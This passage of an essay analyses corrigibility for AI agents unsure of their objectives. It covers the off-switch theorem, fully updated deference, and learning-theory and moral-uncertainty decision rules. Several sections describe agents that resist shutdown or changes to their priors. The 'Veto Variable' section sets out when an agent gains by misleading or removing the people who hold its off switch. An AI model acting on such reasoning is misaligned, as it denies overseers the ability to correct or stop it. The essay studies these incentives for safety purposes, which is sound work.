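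This dilemma leaves out a case. People may not yet have worked out what they want, so what they do later may depend on the right objective even if nothing they do now reveals it. An agent that expected them to work it out only if it left them alone would learn nothing by staying on. Learning might also be slow or difficult, and in the example staying on loses its advantage if learning lowers the payoff by more than 3. But a more capable agent would probably find easier ways to learn, so designers couldn't count on such obstacles to last.

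Yudkowsky himself suggests an agent that believes its reasoning about its objective will end in the wrong answer, even after accounting for that belief. He compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory in which a man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death, an excellent predictor, has told the man that whichever city he chooses will be the wrong one. An agent in a similar position about its objective might regard shutdown as the only good choice left. But agents normally treat a sign of error as more evidence, update on it and trust the result. Yudkowsky offers the idea as a direction for research and is not sure that any decision theory can supply the reasoning it needs.

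### Whether resistance would be a mistake

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem by describing an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. It is unsure only of the color, so it asks people only about that. When they answer "red", it fights off their attempts to stop it and makes red paperclips.

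In the exchange that accompanies this story, Russell objects that such an agent must have started with a prior that gave zero probability to everything people actually want. If the prior had included the true objective and the agent had reasoned well, its refusal to shut down would not be alarming, because staying on really would be worth 9 to people and shutting down only 6. On this view, the misspecified prior causes the problem, just as the misspecified formula did for Carey's agent with the sign error.

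Russell also thinks that the agent would still let people switch it off. He treats "do nothing, keep observing" as one more act that it can propose, so the off-switch theorem applies unless the agent is certain what people will decide. The numbers support him up to a point. Suppose that staying on leads to the right objective, worth 10, with probability 0.9, and otherwise to an outcome worth 0. A person who could tell these cases apart would switch the agent off only in the bad one and achieve 6 herself, which raises the average from 9 to 9.6. If she also switches it off by mistake in a fraction m of the good cases, the average is

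0.9 · (10 − 4m) + 0.1 · 6 = 9.6 − 3.6m.

This is more than 9 when m is below 1/6, so the sixth policy beats deference only if the agent expects people to use the switch wrongly fairly often. Summaries of Yudkowsky's argument tend to omit this condition.

The agent, however, uses its own candidate objectives to judge whether people are using the switch wrongly, so the paperclip agent considers everyone who tries to stop it mistaken. Yudkowsky expects real agents to be in this position because he thinks every learning rule that anyone can now state would leave an agent's average objective far from human values once the agent no longer expected further evidence to be worth collecting. The agent could still be uncertain at that point.

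He adds that a perfect learning rule would make correcting the agent unnecessary, but would not make the agent correctable. If its designers had left out a line of code, the agent wouldn't let them add it. It would resist a change to its prior over objectives for the same reason that an agent with a fixed goal resists a change to its goal.

Part of the argument holds despite Russell's objection. People want to be able to correct an agent in case they made a mistake in how it learns. The agent is unsure which candidate objective is right, but it doesn't doubt its method of choosing among them, so its uncertainty doesn't cover that mistake. Uncertainty about its objective can make an agent more useful and more willing to ask questions, but designers still have to get the learning rule right.

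It is less clear how close the agent's objective must be to the true one. Russell points out that if the agent's objective gives people 99.9 percent of what the true one would, they are probably still far better off than by their own efforts. In the example, they would get 9.99 rather than the 6 they could get on their own. Such an agent might still refuse to shut down, but people would lose little by it. Yudkowsky expects the error to be large enough to destroy everything people value. Astral Codex Ten says the disagreement depends on whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of what people want that no evidence would correct.

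Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much progress a learning rule represents. Russell compares writing such a rule to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct rule is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of what people want, but he doesn't think anyone knows one.

### When learners come to agree

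An agent can harmlessly stop deferring only if learning leads it to the right objective from any reasonable prior a designer might choose. The best-known reason to expect this is a theorem that the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. According to Parmigiani's summary in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (2012), all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree if they have enough data in common.

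QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the exact condition. Let P and Q be two agents' probabilities for everything they might observe. Suppose that Q gives zero probability to every event to which P gives zero, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with probability 1 according to Q,

sup |P(D | data) − Q(D | data)| → 0,

where D ranges over all future events. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes the expression on the left as the total variation distance, the largest gap between the two agents' probabilities for any event. When neither agent rules out anything the other allows, both are sure that the gap will close.

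Suppose that three assistants predict how often Alice will accept a hotel they propose, and that each proposal is like an independent toss of a biased coin. The first assistant considers every acceptance rate equally likely, so it gives the next proposal a 50 percent chance. The second initially expects 90 percent, with about as much confidence as ten earlier proposals would justify. The third is certain that the rate is at least 80 percent. Alice then accepts 700 of 1,000 proposals. The first two assistants now predict about 70 percent, but the third can't predict less than 80 percent, however much more data it gets.

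The third assistant also shows why the phrase "with probability 1 according to Q" matters. At the start it is certain that its predictions will come to match the first assistant's, because it is certain that Alice will accept at least 80 percent of the time. The theorem applies to it, but its confidence is misplaced. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that the Blackwell–Dubins result, on its Bayesian interpretation, concerns only what a forecaster believes will happen. An agent that has ruled out the truth can therefore still be sure that learning will lead it to the truth.

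The condition can't be weakened much, because *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging. If designers give their agents different lists of candidate objectives, they can't assume that shared evidence will lead the agents to agree, and if every list omits the true objective, the agents can agree and still be wrong.

### Behavior that fits opposite objectives

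Even when merging works, the agents come to agree only about what they can observe, which includes Alice's bookings but not what the bookings are worth to her.

Suppose two assistants consider the same two explanations of why Alice books expensive hotels. In the first, a booking has a value of 10 to her and she nearly always chooses well, while in the second it has a value of -10 and she nearly always chooses badly. Under either explanation, she would book 98 percent of the time, so seeing her book, however many times, doesn't change the probability of either.

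An assistant that starts with 90 percent confidence in the first explanation expects a booking to be worth 8 to her, while one that starts with 10 percent expects −8. After a thousand bookings, the two assistants make the same predictions about her but act in opposite ways on her behalf.

One might hope that agents would prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this doesn't help. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. An explanation consists of a reward function, which says what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behavior. Once a program contains Alice's full pattern of behavior, it needs very little more to express any of these explanations:

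- She wants to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds.
- She wants nothing, and her behavior would be the same whatever she wanted.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and she always fails.

They also prove that, in any reasonable programming language, every explanation has a counterpart of about the same length that reverses everything Alice wants. An assistant therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to decide whether to help her or thwart her.

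The explanation most people would accept is probably longer than these, because it has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of the case but don't prove it.

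Asking Alice what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because her answers are more behavior for the assistant to interpret. The assistant needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well. No observation could supply these. Armstrong and Mindermann don't regard the problem as hopeless, because people often agree about what others want and so must already share some such assumptions. Agents with the same assumptions could converge on the same objective, but agents with different assumptions might not, however long they observed people.

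The repair that Yudkowsky rejected still fails when behavior can't reveal the objective, because an assistant that considers the two explanations of Alice equally likely expects her decisions to be no better than chance. It can't learn what she wants by watching her, and it has no reason to let her decide.

### Human override as a cost

An agent that has finished learning is in much the same position as one that was certain from the beginning. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark works out how such an agent would evaluate people's power to stop it. Suppose the agent would achieve 10 if nobody intervened and 0 if people did, and the probability that they will intervene is 0.2. It then expects to achieve 8, which is 2 less than if people couldn't intervene. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time to achieve, unless the goal itself requires people to exist and do well.

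What the agent does about this cost depends on prices. It can accept the cost, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the switch, or remove them. Clark compares each alternative with simply accepting the cost:

R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d).

Here q is the chance that the attempt works, Δ is the amount it recovers, c is what the agent gives up to make it, and p is the chance that it provokes an intervention. The agent already expects to lose d, and a provoked intervention raises its loss to d′. Suppose that an attempt to influence the overseers would recover 1.5 with probability 0.5 and provoke a shutdown with probability 0.2. The agent would lose 0.85 on average even if c is zero, so it does not try. If the chance of provoking a shutdown falls to 0.05, it would gain 0.35 on average. Clark's argument establishes an incentive, but not that agents will act on it.

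The argument covers only agents whose goals are "settled", which for Clark means that they expect no benefit from intervention, either as information about their goals or as a correction of their mistakes. An agent that is certain it should build a bridge but expects engineers to catch errors in its drawings isn't settled, and it may value their power to stop the work. So an agent can have reason to accept correction even when it is certain of its objective. Clark warns that this reason weakens as an agent becomes more competent and expects to make fewer errors.

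The argument also bears on the claim that deference can safely end once an agent has learned the right objective. An agent that aimed at everyone's total welfare would have no reason to get rid of people, but it might still mislead the few who hold the switch, because harm to a small group barely changes the total. Clark's rough figure is 20,000 overseers in a population of 8.1 billion, or about 2.5 in a million. But if everyone's welfare includes having informed control over the agent, misleading the overseers harms the whole population. An objective that captured nearly everything people want could therefore still give the agent a reason to weaken their control, if it left out the value they place on control itself.

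Clark makes an exception for agents that are unsure of their objectives and correctly treat people as the source of those objectives, since they have the same reason as Rob to keep the off switch. But Clark thinks the exception covers shutdown more surely than changes to the objective. If Rob's programmers decided that it should serve a hotel chain instead of Alice, Rob would expect the change to make Alice worse off, and its doubts about her taste in hotels would give it no reason to accept. Yudkowsky makes the same point about changes to the prior.

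An agent qualifies for Clark's exception while it expects to learn something from people, but it may stop qualifying once it expects to learn nothing more, a problem known as fully updated deference.

### Deference as a separate goal

A designer can also reward deference directly. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five scores and adds them up, with weights large enough that the more important scores always outweigh the less important ones. From most to least important, the scores reward the agent for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding actions with large side effects, and doing its task well.

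Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. The agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off, so failing to wait lowers its total by 14. A false message lowers its total by 8 in the same way. The score for side effects runs from −1 to 0 and can change the total by at most 3. If the task score runs from −1 to 1, it can change the total by at most 2. Even if failing to wait improved the scores for truthfulness, side effects and task performance as much as possible, the agent would gain only 13, which is less than the 14 it would lose, so it always waits.

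This calculation doesn't depend on what the agent believes about people's wants or how often they make mistakes, so the agent waits whatever its prior, even if it is certain of its task. In the off-switch theorem, agents converge like this only if Alice is infallible, but here the convergence comes from the scoring. In a single round, the sixth policy also fails, because nothing the agent could learn about its task would make up for what it loses by acting without approval.

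The agent also waits when waiting is a bad idea. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, it would ask about legacy code too, which lowers the payoff unless the agent can tell the user which code it holds. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. If an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the overseer approves everything, a perfectly corrigible agent waits, gets approval and takes the action, for a payoff of −2. To guarantee that people don't lose on average, Nayebi has to add Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

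A real system would have to learn the five scores from data and would get them slightly wrong. Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation in a single round grows at most in proportion to the error. With the weights above, that chance is at most about 9 percent if the agent plans perfectly, any side effect carries the full penalty of 3, and the total score is off by no more than 0.01. Larger gaps between the weights lower this limit.

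Over many rounds, an agent might accept a penalty now to improve its scores later, so its loss from breaking a rule has to exceed anything it could gain afterwards. In Nayebi's proof, larger weights can ensure this only if the agent values each round's score at less than half the previous round's. For more patient agents, Nayebi proposes limiting the size of the rewards. An agent that carries out long projects can hardly do without patience, and it also has the most time in those projects to learn its objective and act on what it has learned.

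## How an agent weighs rival objectives against each other

Nayebi's agent adds up five scores, using weights that its designer chose. An agent that is unsure of its objective also adds up scores, one for each candidate objective, and weights them by probability. But the total depends on the units in which it measures each candidate, and its prior doesn't determine those units. Rob didn't have this problem with the hotel because every candidate was an amount on Alice's own scale.

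Suppose a farm manager has to decide whether to spray a field against insects. She gives a probability of 0.95 to objective A, which counts only the interests of people, and 0.05 to objective B, which also counts those of insects. Spraying scores 10 points higher than not spraying under A, but 1,000 points lower under B because the field holds so many insects. Spraying therefore has an expected gain of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so she doesn't spray. If she first scales down B's scores so that its best and worst options are 10 points apart, as they are under A, the expected loss falls to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and she sprays.

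Whether managers with different priors act alike also depends on the choice of units. With the original numbers, any manager who assigns B a probability above about 1 percent (10/1,010) leaves the field alone, so managers at 2 percent and 90 percent act the same way. With equal ranges, the threshold is 50 percent, so those two managers act differently.

Rescaling utilities doesn't change the choices of an agent with a single objective. If it multiplies every utility by a positive number k and adds a constant c, an expected utility of E becomes kE + c, and the options stay in the same order. With two objectives, multiplying only one of them changes how much weight it gets against the other. Boutilier (2003) examined this problem for software that makes decisions for users whose utility functions it doesn't know exactly. Such software can maximize "expected expected utility", which averages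 over both the possible outcomes and the possible utility functions. Boutilier points out that the resulting decisions depend on exactly how one represents each utility function, and uses the axioms of decision theory to work out when the method is sensible.

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask what to do under moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) consider people who know all the relevant facts but not which moral theory is right. They call the strength of the reasons for an option its choiceworthiness, and argue that if the theories share a scale, one should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. One can assign probabilities to moral theories even though moral truths are not a matter of chance. The digits of π are not a matter of chance either, but someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit should still pay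 up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7.

### Whether two objectives share a scale

The farm manager has a good reason to keep the original scores. A and B differ only over who counts, so a benefit to a person is presumably worth the same under both. Shrinking B's scores a hundredfold would imply that people matter a hundredth as much under B as under A, and caring about insects is no reason to think that. MacAskill and colleagues use a similar pair of theories, one of which leaves out animals, to argue that the spread of a theory's scores doesn't determine how it compares with other theories.

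Other pairs of theories have less in common. Utilitarians want to maximize total well-being, while prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. The utilitarian counts the years in a life, and the prioritarian takes their square root. Both think that saving the two women is twice as good as saving one, but using this agreement to define a common unit gives an exchange rate that depends on the women's ages. If they are 16, saving one is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If they are 64, it is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only about 0.54 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nearly 17 utilitarian ones.

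Some philosophers conclude from such cases that comparisons between moral theories are meaningless. MacAskill and colleagues think this goes too far, because people make such comparisons all the time. It makes sense to say, for example, that James regards extramarital sex as a minor wrong and Jane regards it as an abomination. They propose that each theory has infinitely many versions that rank the options the same way but differ in how much is at stake. A person must then divide her credence, or degree of belief, among the versions as well as among the theories.

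This makes the exchange rate one more thing to be unsure about, and the result of averaging over it can depend on which objective's stakes are held fixed. Suppose the farm manager thinks B's stakes are equally likely to be 100 times A's or a tenth of A's. If she fixes A's stakes at 10, B's are either 1,000 or 1, which averages about 500. B then outweighs A by 25 to 9.5, so she doesn't spray. If she instead fixes B's stakes at 1,000, A's are either 10 or 10,000, which averages about 5,000. A then outweighs B by about 4,750 to 50, so she sprays. Her beliefs about the ratio are the same in both calculations, so to choose between them she also needs a view on which objective's stakes are in doubt.

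### Four procedures for one choice

Now give the manager a third option, a more expensive spray that spares half the insects.

| | Value under A (0.95) | Value under B (0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spray | 10 | 0 |
| Selective spray | 9.6 | 500 |
| No spray | 0 | 1,000 |

Her choice depends on the procedure she follows.

| Procedure | Ordinary spray | Selective spray | No spray | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
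| Maximize expected choiceworthiness | 9.5 | 34.1 | 50 | No spray |
| Normalize variance, then do the same | 2.06 | 2.03 | 0.12 | Ordinary spray |
| Follow the most probable theory | 10 | 9.6 | 0 | Ordinary spray |
| Let a parliament bargain | – | – | – | Selective spray |

Following the most probable theory spares the manager from comparing A's units with B's. But suppose she realizes that A comes in 20 slightly different versions, all equally likely and all implying that she should spray. Each version has a probability of 0.0475, so B, at 0.05, becomes her most probable theory and she stops spraying. MacAskill and colleagues raise this objection. She could avoid the problem by choosing the option most likely to be right, but that rule also ignores how much is at stake.

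Their example of a doctor, Susan, shows why stakes matter. Susan is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees has any moral value. One of her options is fine if their welfare has no value and extremely wrong if it has a lot, another is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the sensible choice, even though Susan is certain that it isn't the best one. As with the executors who could divide a gift between the hospital and the school, a compromise that is only slightly wrong under each objective can lead agents with very different priors to make the same choice.

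MacAskill and colleagues recommend normalizing variance only when theories have no common scale. The manager divides each objective's scores by their standard deviation, which is about 4.6 for A and 408 for B, and then averages the results as usual. The aim is to give theories "equal say", so that each influences decisions in proportion to its probability.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed making the ranges equal, which has the same aim and also leads the manager to use the ordinary spray. This method goes wrong when one theory sorts almost everything into "right" and "wrong" and another has a few extreme outcomes far from the rest. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who could lie to a murderer to save her family. She is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony, and 1 percent confident that lying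 is absolutely wrong. With equal ranges, the lie counts as badly under the absolutist theory as that agony does under utilitarianism, so Sophie tells the truth, and would even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million. Normalizing variance reduces this distortion because a theory that puts most options at its two extremes has a large variance for its range.

Both methods have another weakness, which is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the manager in the farm example could also burn the crop, which is worth −20 under A and 0 under B. This widens the spread of A's scores, so A's differences among the other options count for less. After normalizing variance, the selective spray scores 0.81 and the ordinary spray 0.78, so she switches to the selective spray. Two managers with identical priors would therefore act differently because only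 one of them could burn the crop. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept this kind of result. The alternative is to measure the spread over every conceivable option, and they doubt that anyone could do that.

In a parliament, each objective gets imaginary delegates in proportion to its probability, so A has 95 seats and B has 5. The outcome depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. Suppose they would then draw lots, with A's delegates getting their way 95 percent of the time. The draw is worth 9.5 under A and 50 under B. The selective spray is worth 9.6 under A and 500 under B. It is the only option that both sides prefer to the draw, so they agree on it. They never have to compare A's units with B's, so multiplying all of B's scores by a million would not change the outcome.

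The bargain is fragile, however. If the selective spray were worth 9.4 under A, A's delegates would prefer the draw. If the majority could decide alone, it would use the ordinary spray without bargaining. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that parliaments and similar schemes all contain a version of the exchange-rate problem, and here whoever writes the rule for a failed negotiation decides how much influence B's 5 seats have.

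### Theories on which nothing matters

An objective under which every option is equally good has no influence on an agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness. However probable the objective is, it adds the same amount to every option's total and leaves the ranking unchanged. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, argues that when deciding how to act, we must reject theories on which no action is better than any other, whatever their probability. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, give the example of someone who is 99.9 percent sure of such a theory and divides the remaining 0.1 percent equally between two others. She ranks her options as she would if she gave each of those two a probability of one half.

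Suppose one farm manager has no doubt that something matters, and another is 90 percent sure that nothing does. If the second divides the remaining 10 percent between A and B in the same ratio as the first, the two act alike. This is a strong form of convergence, since it holds for any degree of doubt short of certainty. But managers who disagree about the relative probabilities of A and B may still act differently.

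It also applies only to theories on which all options are equal. Under some theories, some pairs of options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Such a theory has no score for those options to add to the total. MacAskill and colleagues warn that any credence in a theory with radical incomparability might leave almost every option without a well-defined expected choiceworthiness.

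### Large populations

At the other extreme, one theory can determine almost all of an agent's choices, even if the agent thinks the theory is probably false. Greaves and Ord show how this happens in population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist. The value of a state of affairs is the total well-being of all past, present and future people according to the Total View, and their average well-being according to the Average View.

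Suppose n people have an average well-being of 50, and one can add a person with a well-being of 10. This raises the total by 10 and lowers the average by 40/(n + 1). For someone who gives the Total View 1 percent and the Average View 99 percent, and counts a unit of each equally, the addition is an improvement if

0.01 × 10 > 0.99 × 40/(n + 1),

which is true once about 400 people exist. If she counts a unit of average well-being a million times as heavily, it takes about 400 million people, which is still far fewer than are alive today. Changing the exchange rate moves the threshold but doesn't remove it, because the stakes under the Average View keep shrinking as the population grows while those under the Total View stay the same.

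Greaves and Ord find the same pattern for several other theories, including views that count only people who already exist. At any fixed exchange rate, an agent with any credence in the Total View ranks the options as that view does once enough people are involved. Agents whose credences in it are 1 percent and 90 percent therefore end up acting alike, although they still disagree about what is good.

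In one case, the agents converge on caution. People alive today can enjoy slightly better lives if they accept a slightly higher risk of human extinction. Suppose that avoiding the risk reduces the lifetime well-being of each of 7 billion people by 0.1 percent and lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 7 billion new people a century, 70 trillion future lives are at stake. Avoiding the risk then saves the equivalent of 700 million lives and loses the equivalent of 7 million. The net gain on the Total View is 99 times the loss on a view that counts only present people. An agent will avoid the risk if its credence in the Total View is more than about 1 percent of its credence in the other view.

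In another case, the agents converge on bold action. Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity could settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each. Each planet would have a tenth of Earth's population, with lives half as good. To launch the project, people alive at the time would have to give up 10 percent of their quality of life for a century. On the Total View, the benefit is 100 million times as large as the loss on a view that considers only present people. So an agent with a credence of just over one in 100 million in the Total View would impose this sacrifice. The method does not inherently favor caution, because the agent does whatever the high-stakes theory recommends.

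Both estimates assume that a benefit to someone already alive has the same value under both views. If an agent instead gives theories equal influence, Greaves and Ord find that it is considerably harder for one theory to overpower the rest.

The agents might also converge on the opposite behavior. On critical-level views, an extra life is an improvement only if its well-being is above some threshold. An agent with credence in several such views acts as if it held a single one, whose threshold is the average of theirs weighted by credence. The Total View has a threshold of zero. Suppose an agent gives it 40 percent credence and gives 10 percent to a view with a threshold of 60. Together these are equivalent to one view with a threshold of 12, held with 50 percent credence. If future people would have a well-being of 10, each of them counts as a loss, and the more of them there could be, the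 more strongly the agent opposes bringing them into existence. It would stay on Earth and have less reason to guard against extinction.

### Small credences in enormous stakes

Many people would see such results as a reason to reject the method. MacAskill and colleagues discuss an argument by the philosopher Brian Hedden, who considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the gain in the total is 12 billion times the loss in the average. An agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness would therefore adopt the policy unless it was more than 99.99999999 percent sure of the Average View. Hedden calls this result crazy. Greaves and Ord sympathize somewhat with people who reject the method on such grounds but, according to MacAskill and colleagues,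 are inclined to accept the conclusion.

Choosing a different exchange rate helps only temporarily. Eckersley notes that a weighting that seems sensible for today's population might give average well-being almost no influence if new technology allowed a much larger population.

The problem is worse if the stakes are infinite. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 percent sure that he should, but has 1 percent credence in a theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If he represents that theory by giving the lie a value of minus infinity, he must not lie, however small his credence in the theory. But he should also have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. With infinities on both sides, neither option has a defined expected value, so he can't use expected value to choose between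 them.

Ross considered two responses to this problem, known as fanaticism. We could either accept the conclusion or say that a reasonable person would give such theories no more than an infinitesimal probability. MacAskill and colleagues reject the first response because accepting the conclusion doesn't help if the sums are undefined, and the second because a credence of zero would mean that no evidence could change Doug's mind.

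Their main reply is that the problem also arises outside morality, since a small chance of an infinitely good heaven has the same effect on decisions made under ordinary uncertainty about facts. They expect a solution for one kind of uncertainty to work for the other, but know of no fully satisfactory one. This is a fair defense of treating the two alike. But until someone finds a solution, an agent that follows the method has to exclude some candidate objectives or cap their stakes, and agents that do this differently may act differently.

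Doug could also treat the absolutist theory as only a ranking, with no amounts attached, or suppose that the two theories agree on how bad a lie is rather than on how good it is to save a life. Either approach may allow him to lie. MacAskill and colleagues admit that it seems more natural to suppose the theories agree on the value of saving a life.

Very large stakes can also lead agents who agree about almost everything to act differently. Suppose two farm managers each give a probability of 0.92 to objective A, which favors spraying by 10. They divide the rest between B, which favors leaving the field alone by 1,000, and a third objective, C, which favors spraying by 1,000 because it holds that the insects' lives contain more suffering than pleasure. One manager gives B 0.05 and C 0.03. For her, the expected value of leaving the field alone is 50 and that of spraying is 0.92 × 10 + 0.03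 × 1,000 = 39.2, so she doesn't spray. The other gives B 0.03 and C 0.05, which makes the figures 30 and 59.2, so she sprays. They act in opposite ways because their probabilities for B and C differ by two percentage points, though hardly anyone could defend an exact probability that an insect's life is worth living.

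## Decision rules for agents without precise probabilities

An agent that can't defend an exact probability, like either of the farm managers, could instead hold a credal set, which is a set of probability functions covering the range its evidence supports.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues for credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, using the example of donating money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives may make the future population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children, and studies disagree about which effect is stronger. People also disagree about whether a larger population would be better, which is partly a question about what to value. Mogensen thinks a single exact distribution would badly understate how unsure we are about all this. Assigning a probability to each distribution in the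 set would average them into a single distribution, which is more precise than the evidence supports.

An agent with a credal set has a whole range of expected utilities for each option, so it needs a new rule for choosing.

### Five rules and one case

Suppose an agent has two candidate objectives, A and B, measured on the same scale, and its credence in A lies anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Serving A has a value of 10 if A is right and −10 if B is right. Serving B has a value of −10 if A is right and 10 if B is right. Holding back has a value of −1 either way. If the credence in A is p, the expected value is 20p − 10 for serving A, 10 − 20p for serving B, and −1 for holding back.

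An expected utility maximizer would serve A if p were 0.51 and B if p were 0.49, and it would never hold back. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, treats this kind of sensitivity as the reason to look for other rules, since any particular p within the range would be arbitrary. Five rules are in common use:

- **Maximality** permits an option unless some single alternative has higher expected utility on every probability function in the set.
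- **E-admissibility** permits an option only if it is best on at least one function.
- **Γ-maximin** picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.
- **Γ-maximax** picks the option whose highest expected utility is highest.
- **Minimax regret** picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest, where regret is how far the option falls short of the best one on a given function.

| | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Greatest regret |
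|---|---|---|---|
| Serve A | −4 | 4 | 8 |
| Serve B | −4 | 4 | 8 |
| Hold back | −1 | −1 | 5 |

An agent that follows Γ-maximin or minimax regret holds back. One that follows Γ-maximax is indifferent between serving A and serving B. E-admissibility also permits only these two options, because at least one of them is worth at least 0 whatever p is. Maximality permits all three options. Serving A is worse than holding back if p is 0.3, and serving B is worse if p is 0.7, so neither beats holding back under every probability function.

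Every E-admissible option is also maximal, as De Bock (2020) points out in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, and the two rules coincide when the set contains only one function. De Bock also notes that one can read the surviving options as those the agent has no basis for choosing between, rather than as options it has chosen. Two agents with the same beliefs could therefore both follow maximality and act differently.

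The rules can disagree even further. Troffaes considers bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28 and 70 percent. One bet pays 4 on heads, another pays 4 on tails, a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a fourth pays 2.35 for certain. Γ-maximin picks the certain 2.35, and Γ-maximax picks the bet that pays 4 on tails. E-admissibility permits the first three bets, and maximality permits all four. As an agent's beliefs become more definite, E-admissibility and maximality permit fewer options. Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax usually pick a single option even when the agent knows nothing.

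### How far the caution extends

Γ-maximin gives agents with different leanings a shared reason for caution, which averaging could not provide. With the payoffs above, an agent holds back whenever its lowest credence in A is below 0.45 and its highest is above 0.55. An agent with a range of 0.2 to 0.6 leans toward B and one with a range of 0.4 to 0.8 leans toward A, yet both hold back. Their caution comes from the decision rule, as it did for the robot that avoided lava.

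Minimax regret is less reliable in this respect. For the agent that leans toward B, the maximum regret is 4 if it serves B and 7 if it holds back, so it serves B. The other agent serves A.

Even Γ-maximin recommends holding back only because the options don't include choosing at random. Suppose the agent could toss a fair coin and serve A on heads and B on tails. The toss is worth 0 whatever p is, which is more than the −1 from holding back, so none of the five rules would now permit holding back. But if the coin lands on heads, serving A might be worth −4, and a Γ-maximin agent that reconsiders will hold back after all. It can benefit from the toss only if it can commit to the result.

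If holding back were worth 1 instead of −1, it would beat the toss. E-admissibility would permit it too, because it would be the best option for any p between 0.45 and 0.55. So whether these agents share a tendency to hold back depends a good deal on what holding back is worth.

### Adding someone to ask

As a fourth option, the agent can now ask a person which objective is right and then obey the answer. Asking lowers its payoff by 1. If the person is always right, asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9 on every function in the set. No other option is worth more than 4 on any of them, so all five rules recommend asking. They would also recommend it for any range of credences strictly between 0.05 and 0.95.

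If the person has probability r of being right, whichever objective is correct, asking is worth 20r − 11. If the agent knows only that r is between 0.4 and 1, asking could be worth anything from −3 to 9, and the rules again lead to different choices.

| Rule | No one to ask | Person always right | Right with probability 0.4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | hold back | ask | hold back |
| Minimax regret | hold back | ask | ask |
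| Γ-maximax | serve A or B | ask | ask |
| E-admissibility | serve A or B | ask | ask, serve A or serve B |
| Maximality | anything | ask | anything |

The Γ-maximin agent doesn't ask because it assumes the adviser has the lowest possible reliability, which is below 0.5. It would ask only if that lowest value were above 0.5. The minimax-regret agent also considers what it would lose by not asking a perfect adviser. Its greatest possible regret is 10 if it doesn't ask and 7 if it does, so it asks.

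An agent with precise beliefs could decide more easily. If its credence in A were 0.6 and it thought the person was right 70 percent of the time, asking would be worth 3 and serving A would be worth 2, so it would ask. When the person is always right, all five rules recommend deferring, even if the agent's beliefs about the objective are vague. But vague beliefs about how often the person is right can stop it from deferring.

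### Regret and the choice of questions

Minimax regret has a practical use when a system is unsure of a reward function. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, suppose that a system knows only a set of rewards its user might have. This is a more extreme kind of ignorance than a range of credences, because the system has no probabilities over the rewards at all. Write V(π, r) for the value of policy π under reward function r. The greatest regret of π is

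max over r of [ max over π′ of V(π′, r) − V(π, r) ],

and the system follows the policy that makes this as small as possible. If the result is δ, no other policy can do better by more than δ, whatever the user's true rewards are.

Earlier work on uncertain decision problems mostly planned for the worst case, a method known as maximin. Suppose one plan is worth 0 under one reward function and 100 under another, while a second plan is worth 1 under both. Maximin picks the second plan to avoid the possible 0, though it gains only 1. Minimax regret picks the plan whose largest possible shortfall from the best available plan is smallest. This is the first plan, which falls short by at most 1, while the second can fall short by 99. A robot using minimax regret would therefore be less likely to avoid something unfamiliar but valuable, such as a pot of gold.

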